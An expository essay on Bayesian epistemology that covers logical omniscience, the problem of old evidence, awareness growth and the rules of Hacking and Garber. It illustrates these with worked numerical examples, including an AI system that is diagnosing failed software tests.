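# How an AI should revise its credences when it discovers new entailments or new hypotheses

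## Why a fixed set of credences is not enough

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how strongly an agent should believe a statement and how that strength should change as the agent learns more. Philosophers call this degree of belief a *credence* and write it as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that the statement is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. In the standard theory, credences held at a single time should obey the axioms of probability, and a second rule governs how they change when evidence arrives.

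Both rules suit an agent that has worked out every logical consequence of its beliefs and listed in advance every hypothesis it will need. Real agents do neither. A physicist may find, some time after writing down a theory, that it predicts an old measurement, and a doctor may think of a disease that nobody had listed. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed further rules for such discoveries. One small case, in which the standard rules first work and then fail, shows what these proposals are for.

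### Two suspects for a failed test

Suppose a software company gives an AI system the job of diagnosing failed tests. After every change to the code, a test machine runs several hundred automatic checks. One morning eleven checks fail, just after a programmer has rewritten the function that handles dates. The system considers two hypotheses:

- C: the code change is faulty (the new function, the system suspects, skips the last day of the month).
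- M: the test machine is faulty.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the system assumes that exactly one of these is true, with credence 0.6 in C and 0.4 in M. C and M then make up its *possibility space*, the set of possibilities over which an agent spreads its credences at a given time.

These numbers obey the probability axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple version of the axioms for a finite list of possibilities: no credence is negative, the credences in the listed possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any broader statement is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. A set of credences is *coherent*, relative to a stated set of possibilities, if it satisfies the axioms.

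The traditional argument for coherent credences is that they rule out a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Assume that an agent with credence 0.75 in a statement will pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true. If the diagnosing system has credence 0.75 in C and 0.30 in M, which sum to 1.05, it buys a ticket on each, for $75 and $30. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the system spends $105 to get $100 and loses $5 whichever hypothesis is true.

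The argument is weaker than it looks. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, Glymour (1980) pointed out that an agent can also stay safe by declining some bets it thinks favourable, and that there are many statements on which nobody will ever offer a bet. He granted only that probabilities are one way to avoid a certain kind of absurdity.

The phrase "whatever happens" also hides an assumption, because it covers only the possibilities on the system's list. With its original credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the system would pay $60 and $40 for the two tickets and break even if either C or M is true. If both are false, it loses the whole $100. Its credences don't account for this loss because its list doesn't include that case.

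The rule for changing credences is *conditionalization*. When the system learns E, its new credence in H is its old credence in H given E, which is P(H and E)/P(E). Suppose the system reruns the eleven checks on a second machine with a slightly different setup. It assigns probability 0.9 to the checks failing again if the code is faulty, and 0.1 if the first machine is faulty. The checks then fail again.

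| Possibility | Before the rerun | After the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| C, and the checks fail again | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| C, and the checks pass | 0.06 | 0 |
| M, and the checks fail again | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| M, and the checks pass | 0.36 | 0 |

The system's credences in the possibilities that the rerun has excluded drop to 0. It then multiplies the others by 1/0.58 so that they sum to 1. The ratio between the remaining credences stays at 27 to 2. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, divide this conservative rule into two requirements: the agent becomes certain of what it has learned, and its credences conditional on what it has learned stay the same.

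### A derivation that comes after the evidence

Next the system reads the new date function line by line and works out that the suspected fault would break exactly the eleven checks that failed that morning. F is the statement that exactly those eleven checks failed. The system has derived that C, together with the text of the code, *entails* F, meaning that F follows logically from them. This is written C ⊢ F.

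The system's credence in C should surely rise, because a fault in a date function might have broken any of several hundred checks, or none, and this one turns out to break exactly the ones that failed. But the system has nothing to conditionalize on. It has been certain of F since the morning, and conditionalizing on a certainty changes nothing. It has learned only the entailment, and a coherent agent is supposed to have been certain of that already.

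Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, explains why coherence seems to demand *logical omniscience*, certainty of every logical truth and every entailment. He defines coherence as the absence of any series of bets that loses in every possible state of the world. Suppose that before the derivation the system had credence 0.7 in "C entails F". It would then consider $70 a fair price for selling a ticket that pays $100 if C entails F. C does entail F, and logical facts are the same in every possible state of the world, so the system would lose $30 in all of them. A logically omniscient agent sees which of its past observations a hypothesis entails as soon as it considers the hypothesis, so it can never discover such an entailment later.

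Garber thought the demand for logical omniscience absurd as well as inconvenient. Under it, an agent is irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above a million (1,000,003), yet can be rational without knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. One response, which Ian Hacking proposed in 1967, is to weaken coherence so that an agent's credences have to respect only the logic the agent knows.

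The trouble became famous through a case from astronomy. The perihelion of Mercury, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, advances at a rate that Newton's theory does not account for. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains it, and other physicists found the argument very strong. Glymour showed that the standard rules cannot reproduce their judgement. Let T be the new theory and E the old evidence, which everyone already accepts:

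P(E) = 1, and therefore P(E given T) = 1.

P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1/1 = P(T).

This is the *problem of old evidence*. Conditionalizing on evidence that already has credence 1 cannot raise any credence, yet scientists count such evidence in favour of new theories. Glymour's other examples are Copernicus, who argued from observations made over millennia, and Newton, who argued from Kepler's laws. The reply that nobody is completely certain of a measurement does not help much. If P(E) is 0.99 and T entails E, conditionalizing on E raises a credence of 0.30 in T only to about 0.303, a much smaller effect than Mercury had on physicists.

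Glymour objects to a more tempting reply, which is to use the credence one *would* have had in E before learning it, because the history of science seldom supplies a single moment when E was learned. A statistician testing whether a coin is fair has such a moment, and after three tosses uses the probability that the result had before them. Mercury's anomaly was established more gradually. Leverrier computed it in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. That possibility remained open until 1912, when Doolittle reached nearly Newcomb's figure by a different method. Belief in the anomaly grew in stages, and there is no reason to treat any one stage as the right starting point.

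The diagnosing system is better placed than Einstein here, since the eleven failures came in at a recorded minute and one could look up its credence in F just before. But that would answer only the first of two questions that Garber separates. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for general relativity today, when it no longer changes any physicist's mind. Garber was content to leave that to some version of the "would have had" reply. The second is how Einstein's confidence could actually go up in 1915. What his credence would have been in other circumstances cannot explain an actual rise, and the system's credence in C after its derivation needs the same kind of explanation as Einstein's rise.

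Glymour himself came close to such a rule. He doubted that bare entailment is the relation that matters, but he granted that what is new in such cases is typically the discovery that the theory entails the old result. Garber later built a rule on that idea.

### A hypothesis that was not on the list

Later that day, the system considers for the first time that a certificate may have expired. A certificate is a small file that one computer uses to prove its identity to another, and it has an expiry date. If it expired at midnight, every check that contacts an outside server would fail on both machines. Call this hypothesis X, and suppose it excludes both C and M.

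The system's credences have no room for X. It started with P(C or M) = 1, so anything incompatible with both can have at most credence 0. Conditionalization cannot repair this, because for any evidence E with positive probability

P(X given E) = P(X and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

The result holds however good the evidence is. If the system found a log entry recording that the certificate had expired, it would have to attribute the entry to the faulty code or the faulty machine. Strictly speaking, the system had assigned X no credence, not even 0, before the idea came up, because it had never considered X.

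Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a similar case in which a food inspector tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. This result has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen, and 0.2⁵, or about one in three thousand, for a careless one. If she began undecided, conditionalization makes her more than three million times as confident that the kitchen is careless as that it is careful. She then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. Without ordering more dishes, she takes the results she already has as support for this new hypothesis, which seems sensible.

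On the inspector's old possibility space, the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated has probability 0 before the evidence and 0 after it. She became nearly certain about the kitchen by comparing two bad explanations, and the huge ratio did not show how badly both fitted the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that new theories pose a deeper difficulty than old evidence does, because until the inspector can give the new hypothesis a probability, she cannot ask whether the old results raise it.

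Philosophers call this the *problem of new theories*, and Steele and Stefánsson describe it as the counterpart of the problem of old evidence. The two are easy to confuse because a new theory often arrives with an old result that it explains. A case from John Earman, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the difference. The first thing a physics student learns about general relativity is that it entails the advance of Mercury's perihelion. She forms a credence in the new theory and lowers her credence in Newton's. Conditionalizing on the entailment cannot explain the drop, because she had no credence in the entailment until she became certain of it. So a rule for revising credences when someone discovers what a familiar theory entails, as Einstein did, may still not cover a student who has just learned of the theory.

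As a precaution, an AI can reserve some probability from the start for a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true, but deciding how much to reserve is difficult.

### Evidence, entailments and new possibilities

The system has now gone through three kinds of event. When the rerun failed, it received evidence that ruled out some of the possibilities it was already considering. When it traced the date function, it learned an entailment, namely that a faulty change of the suspected kind would always come with those eleven failures. It had previously treated such a change without the failures as possible, and it corrected this without observing anything or thinking of a new hypothesis. When it thought of the certificate, it underwent *awareness growth*, which means considering a proposition for the first time. A rough test for telling the last two apart is whether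 the agent already had a credence in the statement whose probability is now in question. If it did, and changed that credence by thinking alone, it has made a logical discovery.

Awareness growth comes in two forms. *Refinement* splits an old possibility into finer ones, as when the system realises that a faulty machine could mean a full disk or bad memory. *Expansion* adds a possibility incompatible with all those listed before, as the certificate did. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone wondering what is on at the local cinema. At first she assumes the film is either French or German and either a thriller or a comedy, which gives four possibilities. If she then realises that the language might be hard or easy to follow, each of the four splits in two, making eight. If she realises instead that the film might be a drama, she adds two possibilities, a French drama and a German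 drama, to the four she had wrongly thought were the only ones. She could also realise both things at once.

Even refinement requires the agent to choose new credences. In an example from *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, someone has credence 4/5 that Jan is on the political left and 1/5 that Jan is on the right, and then learns to distinguish libertarians from authoritarians on each side. They now need credences for four possibilities, but neither the axioms nor conditionalization settles how to divide the 4/5, or even whether the credences for the two left-wing possibilities must still add up to it.

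de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the division into refinement and expansion, arguing that apparent expansions are refinements too. Suppose someone is given a wrapped book and considers that it might be a novel or a collection of poems. These two do not exhaust the possibilities, so by the ordinary rules for combining statements the person must also have a credence in "neither". Thinking of short stories then splits "neither" in two, much as thinking of prose poems would split "poems". If that is right, the diagnosing system's mistake was to give "neither C nor M" a credence of 0. Steele and Stefánsson hold that certainty is relative to what an agent is currently aware of. On their view, P(C or M) = 1 was acceptable that morning, and thinking of the certificate replaced the whole possibility space with another one.

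The line between new possibilities and new entailments can blur. Someone who thinks for the first time that the world might be a computer simulation undergoes awareness growth, while someone who already had the idea and now follows an argument that certain assumptions make it likely learns an entailment. A third person may have imagined simulations only as a sort of video game, and now thinks that scientists might run them to study the past. This splits an old possibility, which is awareness growth by refinement. But she may also infer from the same thought that simulations would be more common than she had supposed, and that she is therefore more likely to be in one.

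Other cases are unclear because it is hard to say what an agent had already taken into account. A forecaster who estimates a government's chance of falling from past frequencies may never have thought of natural disasters, although disasters brought down some of the governments in the data. Her estimate already allows for them, but she has no separate credence in them. The software system's case could easily have been unclear too. If it had found the certificate by reading a line of code that refuses connections after a given date, it would have thought of the hypothesis and derived what the hypothesis entails in a single step.

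## Hacking's rule of coherence with known logic

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage raised a difficulty for the theory of personal probability, which he had helped to build. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Arithmetic determines the digit, so a coherent bettor must already give the right answer a credence of 1. A real person can comply only by computing the digit, which is foolish if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

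Ian Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He proposed changing what counts as possible in the theory. A bettor who has not computed the digit cannot rule out any of the ten answers, and can reasonably start with a credence of 0.1 in each, even though nine of them are logically impossible.

### What an agent cannot yet rule out

Hacking attached credences to sentences rather than to sets of possible circumstances, which is the more usual choice. "17 × 23 = 391" and "1 + 1 = 2" are true in the same logically possible circumstances, so if credences attached to sets of circumstances, nobody could be sure of one and unsure of the other. An agent's *personal language* consists of the sentences it understands. A sentence in that language is *personally possible* for the agent if it does not know the sentence to be false.

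Hacking then restated the axioms with personal possibility in place of logical possibility:

- No credence is negative.
- If the agent knows that a sentence is true, its credence in the sentence is 1.
- If the agent knows that two sentences are not both true, its credence in "one or the other" is the sum of its credences in the two.

In the standard theory, the last two axioms cover every logical truth and every pair of logically incompatible sentences, whether or not the agent has recognized them. In Hacking's version, they cover only the ones the agent has recognized. Suppose an agent has credences in three sentences, A, B and D, where D is a long-winded way of writing "A or B". Until the agent sees how D relates to A and B, any three credences are coherent. Once it sees that D is their disjunction, its credence in D must be at least as high as its credence in each of them, and no higher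 than the sum of the two. If it later works out that A and B contradict each other, its credence in D must equal that sum.

This fits the way people judge real cases. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, gives the example of the Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's lemma, which are equivalent given the standard axioms of set theory. It is hard to believe that every mathematician who gave them different credences before anyone had proved this was irrational.

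Such judgements are less direct evidence than they seem. Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* that "credence" is a theoretical term, so nobody directly observes that people have credences below 1 in necessary truths. We observe people saying they are more confident that the twelfth digit of π is above 3 than that it is below 3, or complaining about their change after miscounting it. Hacking's theory treats the remark about π as a literal report of two credences. Anyone who wants to keep logical omniscience has to explain the remark some other way.

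Different meanings of "possible" produce different theories, which Hacking ordered by how demanding they are. In the most demanding, "possible" means "logically possible", which yields the standard theory. Hacking's own theory is at the permissive end and requires only that credences respect what the agent knows, in a narrow sense of "know". In this sense, someone can know p, know that if p then q, and know how to draw the inference, yet not know q because they have never considered the two premises together.

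Requiring agents to know just the obvious consequences of what they know still amounts to requiring full logical omniscience. Hacking rejected closure conditions of this kind because they "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring show why he was right. Any long proof is a chain of short, obvious steps, so an agent that knows every obvious consequence of what it knows also knows every line of the proof, including its conclusion.

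### One rule for facts and arithmetic

Hacking also separated two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The static assumption is that an agent's credences at any one time obey the axioms. The dynamic assumption is that the agent changes them by conditionalization. The dynamic assumption does not follow from the static one, because P(H and E)/P(E), which conditionalization uses, is a ratio of two of today's credences, and the axioms do not connect today's credences with tomorrow's.

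The Dutch book argument supports only the static assumption. An agent that announces new odds after learning E withdraws its old ones, and a bookmaker who could not foresee the change cannot profit from it. David Lewis later argued for the dynamic assumption. If an agent plans in advance to change its credences in any other way, a bookmaker who knows the plan can place bets before and after the evidence arrives that together lose the agent money whatever it learns.

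Under both assumptions, which rest on personal possibility, an agent can learn arithmetic the same way it learns facts. Suppose the engineer in charge of the test machine wants to know whether it kept to its schedule, which calls for 17 groups of 23 checks. She has not multiplied the numbers, but she can see that the product is near 400 and ends in 1, and she gives credence 0.4 to "17 × 23 = 391". She gives credence 0.5 to the machine having kept to the schedule, and treats the two questions as independent. She thinks that if the machine departed from the schedule, for example by skipping some groups and repeating others, there is a 0.1 chance that the log has 391 entries. She counts 391 entries, and then does the multiplication.

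| Personal possibility | At first | After counting | After multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to schedule; product is 391; 391 entries | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Kept to schedule; product is not 391; another count | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Did something else; product is 391; 391 entries | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Did something else; product is 391; another count | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Did something else; product is not 391; 391 entries | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 |
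| Did something else; product is not 391; another count | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The engineer conditionalizes on what she finds at each step. The count raises her credence that the machine kept to its schedule from 0.50 to 0.80, and the multiplication then raises it to 0.91. The count also raises her credence in the arithmetic, from 0.40 to 0.88, because she would expect the log to match the schedule if the product is 391. Someone who had known the product all along would have gone directly from 0.50 to the same 0.91 on seeing the count.

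She multiplied after she had counted, and the multiplication still changed her credences, so the example is a small, solved version of the old-evidence problem. The change was possible because her personal language contains the sentence "17 × 23 = 391", which has its own credence. If she had credences only about the schedule and the number of entries, the multiplication would have ruled out only the case in which the machine kept to its schedule and the log had some number of entries other than 391. That case already had credence 0 after the count, so her credences would have stayed the same.

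The diagnosing system is in this position when it works out which checks the suspected fault would break. It can learn from the derivation only if it has a separate sentence for the entailment. Garber's rule for learning that a theory entails known evidence starts from such a sentence.

### When a calculation is worth its cost

Hacking answers Savage's question about the cost of thinking with a worked example. A man can bet on the result of a multiplication in binary notation. He has three candidate answers, with credences 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If he names the right answer, he wins $2 if it is the first or second and $4 if it is the third.

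He can guess. Each guess has the same expected value, since 0.4 × $2 and 0.2 × $4 both come to 80 cents. Or he can calculate first and then name the right answer, whichever it is. Before he begins, the expected prize from doing this is

0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40.

Calculating therefore raises his expected gain by $1.60 before costs. Hacking prices each step of inference at 25 cents. If the calculation takes n steps, the man should do it when 2.40 − 0.25n is more than 0.80, which holds for six steps or fewer, and otherwise guess. With six steps he expects to keep 90 cents, and with seven only 65.

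The standard theory cannot describe this choice. Two of the three answers are logically impossible, so a coherent bettor gives them credence 0, gives the third credence 1, and has nothing to gain from calculating. Hacking lets the man treat all three as possible, so he can work out how much finding the answer is worth. The same reasoning applies to Savage's bettor. If he has a credence of 0.1 in each digit and can win $10 for naming the right one, a guess is worth $1 and computing the digit first is worth up to $9 more.

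The example is tidy because binary multiplication is a fixed routine, so the man can tell from the length of the numbers roughly how much work he faces. Someone trying to prove a conjecture may have no idea whether ten steps or ten million will be enough, or whether a proof exists at all. Estimating the effort also takes effort. Savage's suspicion of a paradox therefore keeps some force, because an agent that must first work out whether each calculation is worthwhile will never get started. In practice, it has to stop somewhere and act on a rough estimate.

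### Careless and dogmatic reasoners

An obvious objection to Hacking's rule is that an agent can satisfy it more easily by reasoning less. An agent that never draws an inference knows very little logic, so the rule constrains its credences very little.

One of Hacking's two replies is a revised Dutch book theorem. The classical bookmaker knows all of logic and can exploit a bettor's failure to prove a theorem. Hacking's bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, and can guarantee a profit exactly when the bettor's credences break the restated axioms. So an agent that knows two sentences exclude each other but bets as if they did not is open to a sure loss it could have foreseen.

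Ellery Eells pointed out in 1985, in a passage that Skipper and Bjerring quote, that this reply does little to answer the complaint. If the bookmaker can exploit only what the bettor has noticed, people count as rational as long as they don't notice their own incoherence, however glaring it is.

The other reply goes further. Hacking wrote that the Dutch book had served to "club a man into reasoning", and that there might be a better club. He had in mind I. J. Good's argument, published the same year, that free information is always worth having. Suppose an agent has to choose between several options and can first learn the answer to some question for free. It can then pick the best option given that answer. The agent can't expect, by its present credences, to do worse this way than by choosing without the answer, and it expects to do better if some answer it takes seriously would change its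 choice. The binary bettor's $2.40 against 80 cents is an example. Reasoning takes time and effort, but the agent should still do it whenever the expected improvement outweighs them.

This gives a sensible account of who deserves blame. A logic teacher who is unsure of a law she has derived a hundred times has no excuse, because she could check it in seconds, but a first-year student who would need half an hour may have a good one. It also explains why logical omniscience looks like an ideal. An agent that could do any amount of reasoning instantly and without using any resources would always have reason to find a proof that might improve a decision.

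But the argument measures the value of thinking by the agent's own credences, which may be unjustified. If the binary bettor has credences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 in the same three answers, guessing the first is worth $1.96 and calculating is worth $2.02 before costs. The difference is 6 cents, so he should not pay for even one step. If he has no good reason for his 0.98, he has made a mistake, but neither Hacking's axioms nor Good's argument identifies it. The complaint about laziness has a good answer, but overconfidence is harder for the theory to handle because an overconfident agent sees no point in checking.

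### Bets, accuracy and the space of possibilities

Hacking applied his idea to betting. A later defence of his static rule, under the name *Personal Probabilism*, extends it to accuracy. The accuracy argument for the probability axioms scores a set of credences by its distance from the truth instead of appealing to bets. One way to measure this distance is to take the gap between each credence and 1 (if the sentence is true) or 0 (if it is false), square the gaps and add them up. A lower score is better, and credences are irrational if another set would score better in every possible case.

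Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of A and B is true and has credence 0.6 in each. Whichever is true, its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50 in either case, so they are certain to be more accurate. The agent is also certain to lose $20 if it bets at its credences, because it pays $60 each for $100 tickets on A and B and collects on only one.

Now suppose the agent knows only that at least one of A and B is true, because it has not yet worked out that they contradict each other. It must then consider a third case, in which both are true. In that case its credences would score 0.32 against 0.50 for the alternative, and both tickets would pay. No other credences beat 0.6 and 0.6 in all three cases, and no set of bets that the agent considers fair loses in all three. Adding this case leaves the arithmetic of both arguments unchanged, so neither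 supports logical omniscience without the further premise that only logically possible cases count. The defence of Personal Probabilism is that an agent can fairly be blamed only for mistakes it could detect from its own position.

The same approach yields a rule for learning, even when the agent had no credence in what it learned. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in B over the three cases amount to weights of 0.4 on A alone, 0.4 on B alone and 0.2 on both. When the agent discovers that A and B contradict each other, it drops the last case and scales up the others, which gives 0.5 and 0.5. It can do this even if its language has no sentence meaning "A and B contradict each other". An agent whose plans for learning do not correspond to any such weighting exposes itself to a sure loss, and some other combination of credences and plans is certain to be more accurate.

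The weights are not always so definite. If the agent also thinks that A and B might both be false, credences of 0.6 in each fit many different weightings. After the agent discovers that A and B contradict each other, the rule allows any credence in A from 0 to 0.5.

Another objection is that the rule might exclude nothing. Dogramaci raises it against a similar theory by the philosopher Robbie Williams, in which the relevant cases are those that *might* obtain as far as the agent is concerned. Suppose a student follows a proof and accepts every premise but stays unsure of the conclusion. The student can always say that the conclusion might be false, and on Williams's account this seems to make the doubt permissible. Any apparent breach of the rules can be redescribed as an extra possibility. Defenders of Personal Probabilism can answer that an agent either has or has not ruled a case out by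 reasoning, whatever the agent goes on to say or feel. Setting a credence is a further step, and the agent can get it wrong. A student who has checked every line of a truth table and still doubts the formula has ruled out its falsehood but failed to adjust their credence to match.

### From what an agent knows to what it can work out

Dogramaci prefers to keep Hacking's link with knowledge, but makes two amendments. First, the requirements depend on what the agent *can* know, since otherwise people could escape a requirement by refusing to believe things. Second, the requirements apply only to sentences that the agent is considering or ought to be considering. The second amendment comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who held that there is no merit in cluttering one's mind with trivial consequences, such as that either birds fly or the moon is cheese.

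David Christensen's example of Kelly shows how the amendments work. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and confident that she is near one, but has not concluded that she is in danger. Christensen treats her failure as a small instance of a general fault, and logical omniscience as the complete absence of that fault. Dogramaci thinks Kelly is at fault because she ought to care whether she is in danger and the conclusion is one easy step away. Most people have no such obligation to care about Fermat's Last Theorem and cannot easily derive it, so they can be perfectly rational without a view on it.

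Dogramaci also thinks that Hacking's axioms describe what an agent's credences should be at a given moment but not how the agent should reach them, so Dogramaci adds norms for reasoning. If an agent is considering p and q, can know that p is not true without q, and has a lower credence in q than in p, it must use that knowledge to raise its credence in q or lower its credence in p. If a detective can know that exactly one of the butler and the maid is the murderer, the detective must make the credences that each is guilty sum to 1. These norms require the agent to repair its credences for the right reason, whereas an agent could satisfy the axioms by accident. But the norms are less informative than conditionalization. If an agent has credence 0.7 in p and 0.4 in q, the first norm lets it change either credence and doesn't specify by how much.

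Skipper and Bjerring build a more exact model of the same idea. Each agent can carry out up to n inference steps, using rules such as "from A and B, infer A". The model puts no logical constraints on the agent's initial credences, but Skipper and Bjerring prove what the agent can achieve by reasoning. If B follows from A within n steps and the agent has credence 0.7 in A, it can reason its way to a credence of at least 0.7 in B. If a logical truth is provable within n steps, the agent can become certain of it. This avoids the collapse into omniscience, because the agent does not already have the consequences of its beliefs, and those more than n steps away may stay out of its reach.

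Skipper and Bjerring's model differs from Hacking's in how it treats contradictions. When the engineer multiplied 17 by 23, she ruled out the cases in which the product was not 391. In Skipper and Bjerring's model, the agent reasons within each case and adds its conclusions to that case without changing the case's probability. If a case contains p, "if p then q" and "not q", the agent adds q and keeps the case, even though it now contains both q and "not q". Because the agent can derive a consequence without ruling out any of the impossible cases it started with, the model is better suited to representing how far an agent can reason than to determining what its credences should then be.

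Francesco Berto and Mark Jago raise a related worry, that the model describes which inferences agents can draw but not which they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that no formal theory should prescribe this, because an agent that drew every inference it could would fill its mind with trivialities. Hacking's betting example suggests that a theory can give some guidance, by comparing a calculation's gain with its cost. If each step costs 25 cents and the gain is $1.60, an agent that can manage ten steps should do a calculation of up to six steps but not one of seven.

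### Two ways of doing without the rule

Some theorists keep the classical standard and measure how far an agent falls short of it. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, take up Savage's challenge by asking how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn from mere thinking or computing. They propose using the *rate of incoherence*, a measure they introduced in 1999, as a guide. Roughly, it compares the agent's loss that a bookmaker can guarantee to the size of the bets.

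A bettor with credence 0.1 in each possible value of a digit of π will sell a $100 ticket on the true value for $10, and a bookmaker who knows the digit makes a certain $90. If a partial calculation raises the bettor's credence in the true value to 0.6, the certain loss falls to $40. On this theory, the bettor can make progress while remaining incoherent throughout, but accepting it means giving up Hacking's verdict that the bettor has done nothing wrong.

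In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) keep his aim of judging people by everyday standards but drop the assumption that an agent has a single set of credences. They represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to a different kind of choice. The engineer might answer "391" at once when asked for 17 × 23, yet hesitate when asked whether 391 is prime. On their account, different credences guide the two answers, and different pieces of obvious logical information become available to her as her attention shifts. Dogramaci finds this approach sensible and expects the right theory to combine it with norms for reasoning.

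### Sentences the agent does not yet have

Hacking's theory covers an agent that learns, by observation or calculation, which sentences of its personal language are true. When an agent acquires a new concept, its language changes, and Hacking held that this case needs a different analysis.

For example, no kind of learning in Hacking's theory could have added the expired certificate to the diagnosing system's list, because every kind works by ruling out possibilities and redistributing their probability among those that remain.

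## Garber's rule for learning that a theory entails known evidence

Garber held that Einstein's confidence rose in 1915 because he discovered an entailment. To turn this idea into a theory, Garber needed a rule for changing credences on learning that one statement entails another. He compared two rules. Under the first, the agent repairs its credences until they cohere again. Under the second, the agent treats the entailment as a further statement with its own credence and conditionalizes on it.

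### Repairing credences until they cohere

The repair rule comes from I. J. Good, and Garber calls it the *evolving probability* model. When an agent learns that A entails B, it sets its credence in B given A to 1 and makes whatever other changes coherence requires.

Some logical discoveries require an agent to change its credences. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey considers an agent with credence 0.3 in one statement and 0.8 in another. To be coherent, it must have a credence of at least 0.1 that both are true. If it then discovers that the two are incompatible, it has to change at least one of its original credences, but coherence does not determine which.

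Learning an entailment also leaves open how the agent should revise its credences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B, and learns that A entails B. B is true whenever A is, so the agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A. The agent could raise its credence in B, lower its credence in A, or do both.

| Response | Credence in A | Credence in B |
|---|---|---|
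| Before the discovery | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Lower A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Raise B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Meet halfway | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditionalize on "not both A and not-B" | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Suppose A is a scientific hypothesis and B is something it predicts. When a scientist discovers that A entails B, the repair rule allows their confidence in A to rise, fall, or stay the same. Garber suspected that the rule is so indefinite because it doesn't take into account how strongly the agent already believed that A entails B. Someone who was nearly sure of the entailment should change their credences very little on seeing the proof.

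Garber accepted some repairs. Someone who gives credence 0.5 to heads on each toss of a coin and 0.25 to three heads in a row has probably made a mistake and should correct it. But if repair is the general rule for learning logic, agents are incoherent most of the time, and coherence becomes a distant goal instead of a requirement. Agents would also learn from proofs by one rule and from observations by another, unless they used the repair rule for both, which would make the effects of observations as indefinite as those of proofs.

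The last row of the table gives a definite answer. The agent conditionalizes on "not both A and not-B", the statement that A is not true while B is false. To do so it needs a credence in A and B together. If it treats them as independent, this is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which leaves 0.24 for the case in which A is true and B is false. The agent drops that case and divides the remaining credences by 0.76:

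new credence in A = 0.06/0.76 ≈ 0.08

new credence in B = 0.20/0.76 ≈ 0.26

Deleting the case in which A is true and B is false can never raise the agent's credence in A or lower its credence in B, whatever its initial credences. An agent that learned entailments this way could therefore never become more confident in a theory by discovering what the theory entails.

### When the evidence is already certain

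Suppose that B is old evidence with credence 1. The agent's credence in B given A is then already 1, so the repair rule changes nothing. Conditionalizing on "not both A and not-B" also changes nothing, because the agent already gives credence 0 to the case in which A is true and B is false. If its credence in A was 0.3, it stays at 0.3 under both methods. Garber considered this the repair rule's most serious fault, because he had set out to solve the problem of old evidence.

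In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, the paper that defends Personal Probabilism, Pettigrew (2020) explains that the problem arises because "not both A and not-B" is much weaker than "A entails B". The first means only that A is not true while B is false, whereas the second means that this combination is impossible. Once astronomers are certain how Mercury moves, they can rule out that some hypothesis about beetles is true and Mercury moves differently. Every hypothesis has this trivial relation to a known fact, but very few entail the fact. The entailment therefore needs its own sentence, as the engineer's multiplication did.

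### A calculator for one problem

Garber's rule, the *conditionalization model*, supplies that sentence. The agent's language includes "A ⊢ B", and the agent assigns it a credence. When the agent discovers the entailment, it conditionalizes on this sentence. The rule gives a definite new credence for every sentence in the language, and it is the same rule the agent uses for observations.

The obstacle is the Dutch book against the diagnosing system, which sold a $100 ticket on "C entails F" for $70 and so lost money in every logically possible state of the world. Garber responds by asking why only those states should count.

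They would matter for what Garber calls a scientific robot, a universal learning machine that takes in all available information and produces credences about everything. It would need a single language able to express every hypothesis, every piece of evidence and all of mathematics. The possible states of the world would be all the consistent ways of assigning truth values to the sentences of that language, and every true entailment would hold in all of them. Garber doubts that such a language could exist, and points out that working scientists and statisticians do not apply Bayesian methods in this way.

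He compares their practice to using a hand-held calculator. For each problem, they enter only the relevant sentences and their credences in them. The calculator treats each sentence as *atomic*, with no internal structure. Its users know what the sentences mean, and use those meanings to choose the starting credences and to decide whether an observation has turned out as predicted. The calculator treats "h ⊢ e" as a third atomic sentence, alongside the hypothesis h and the evidence e.

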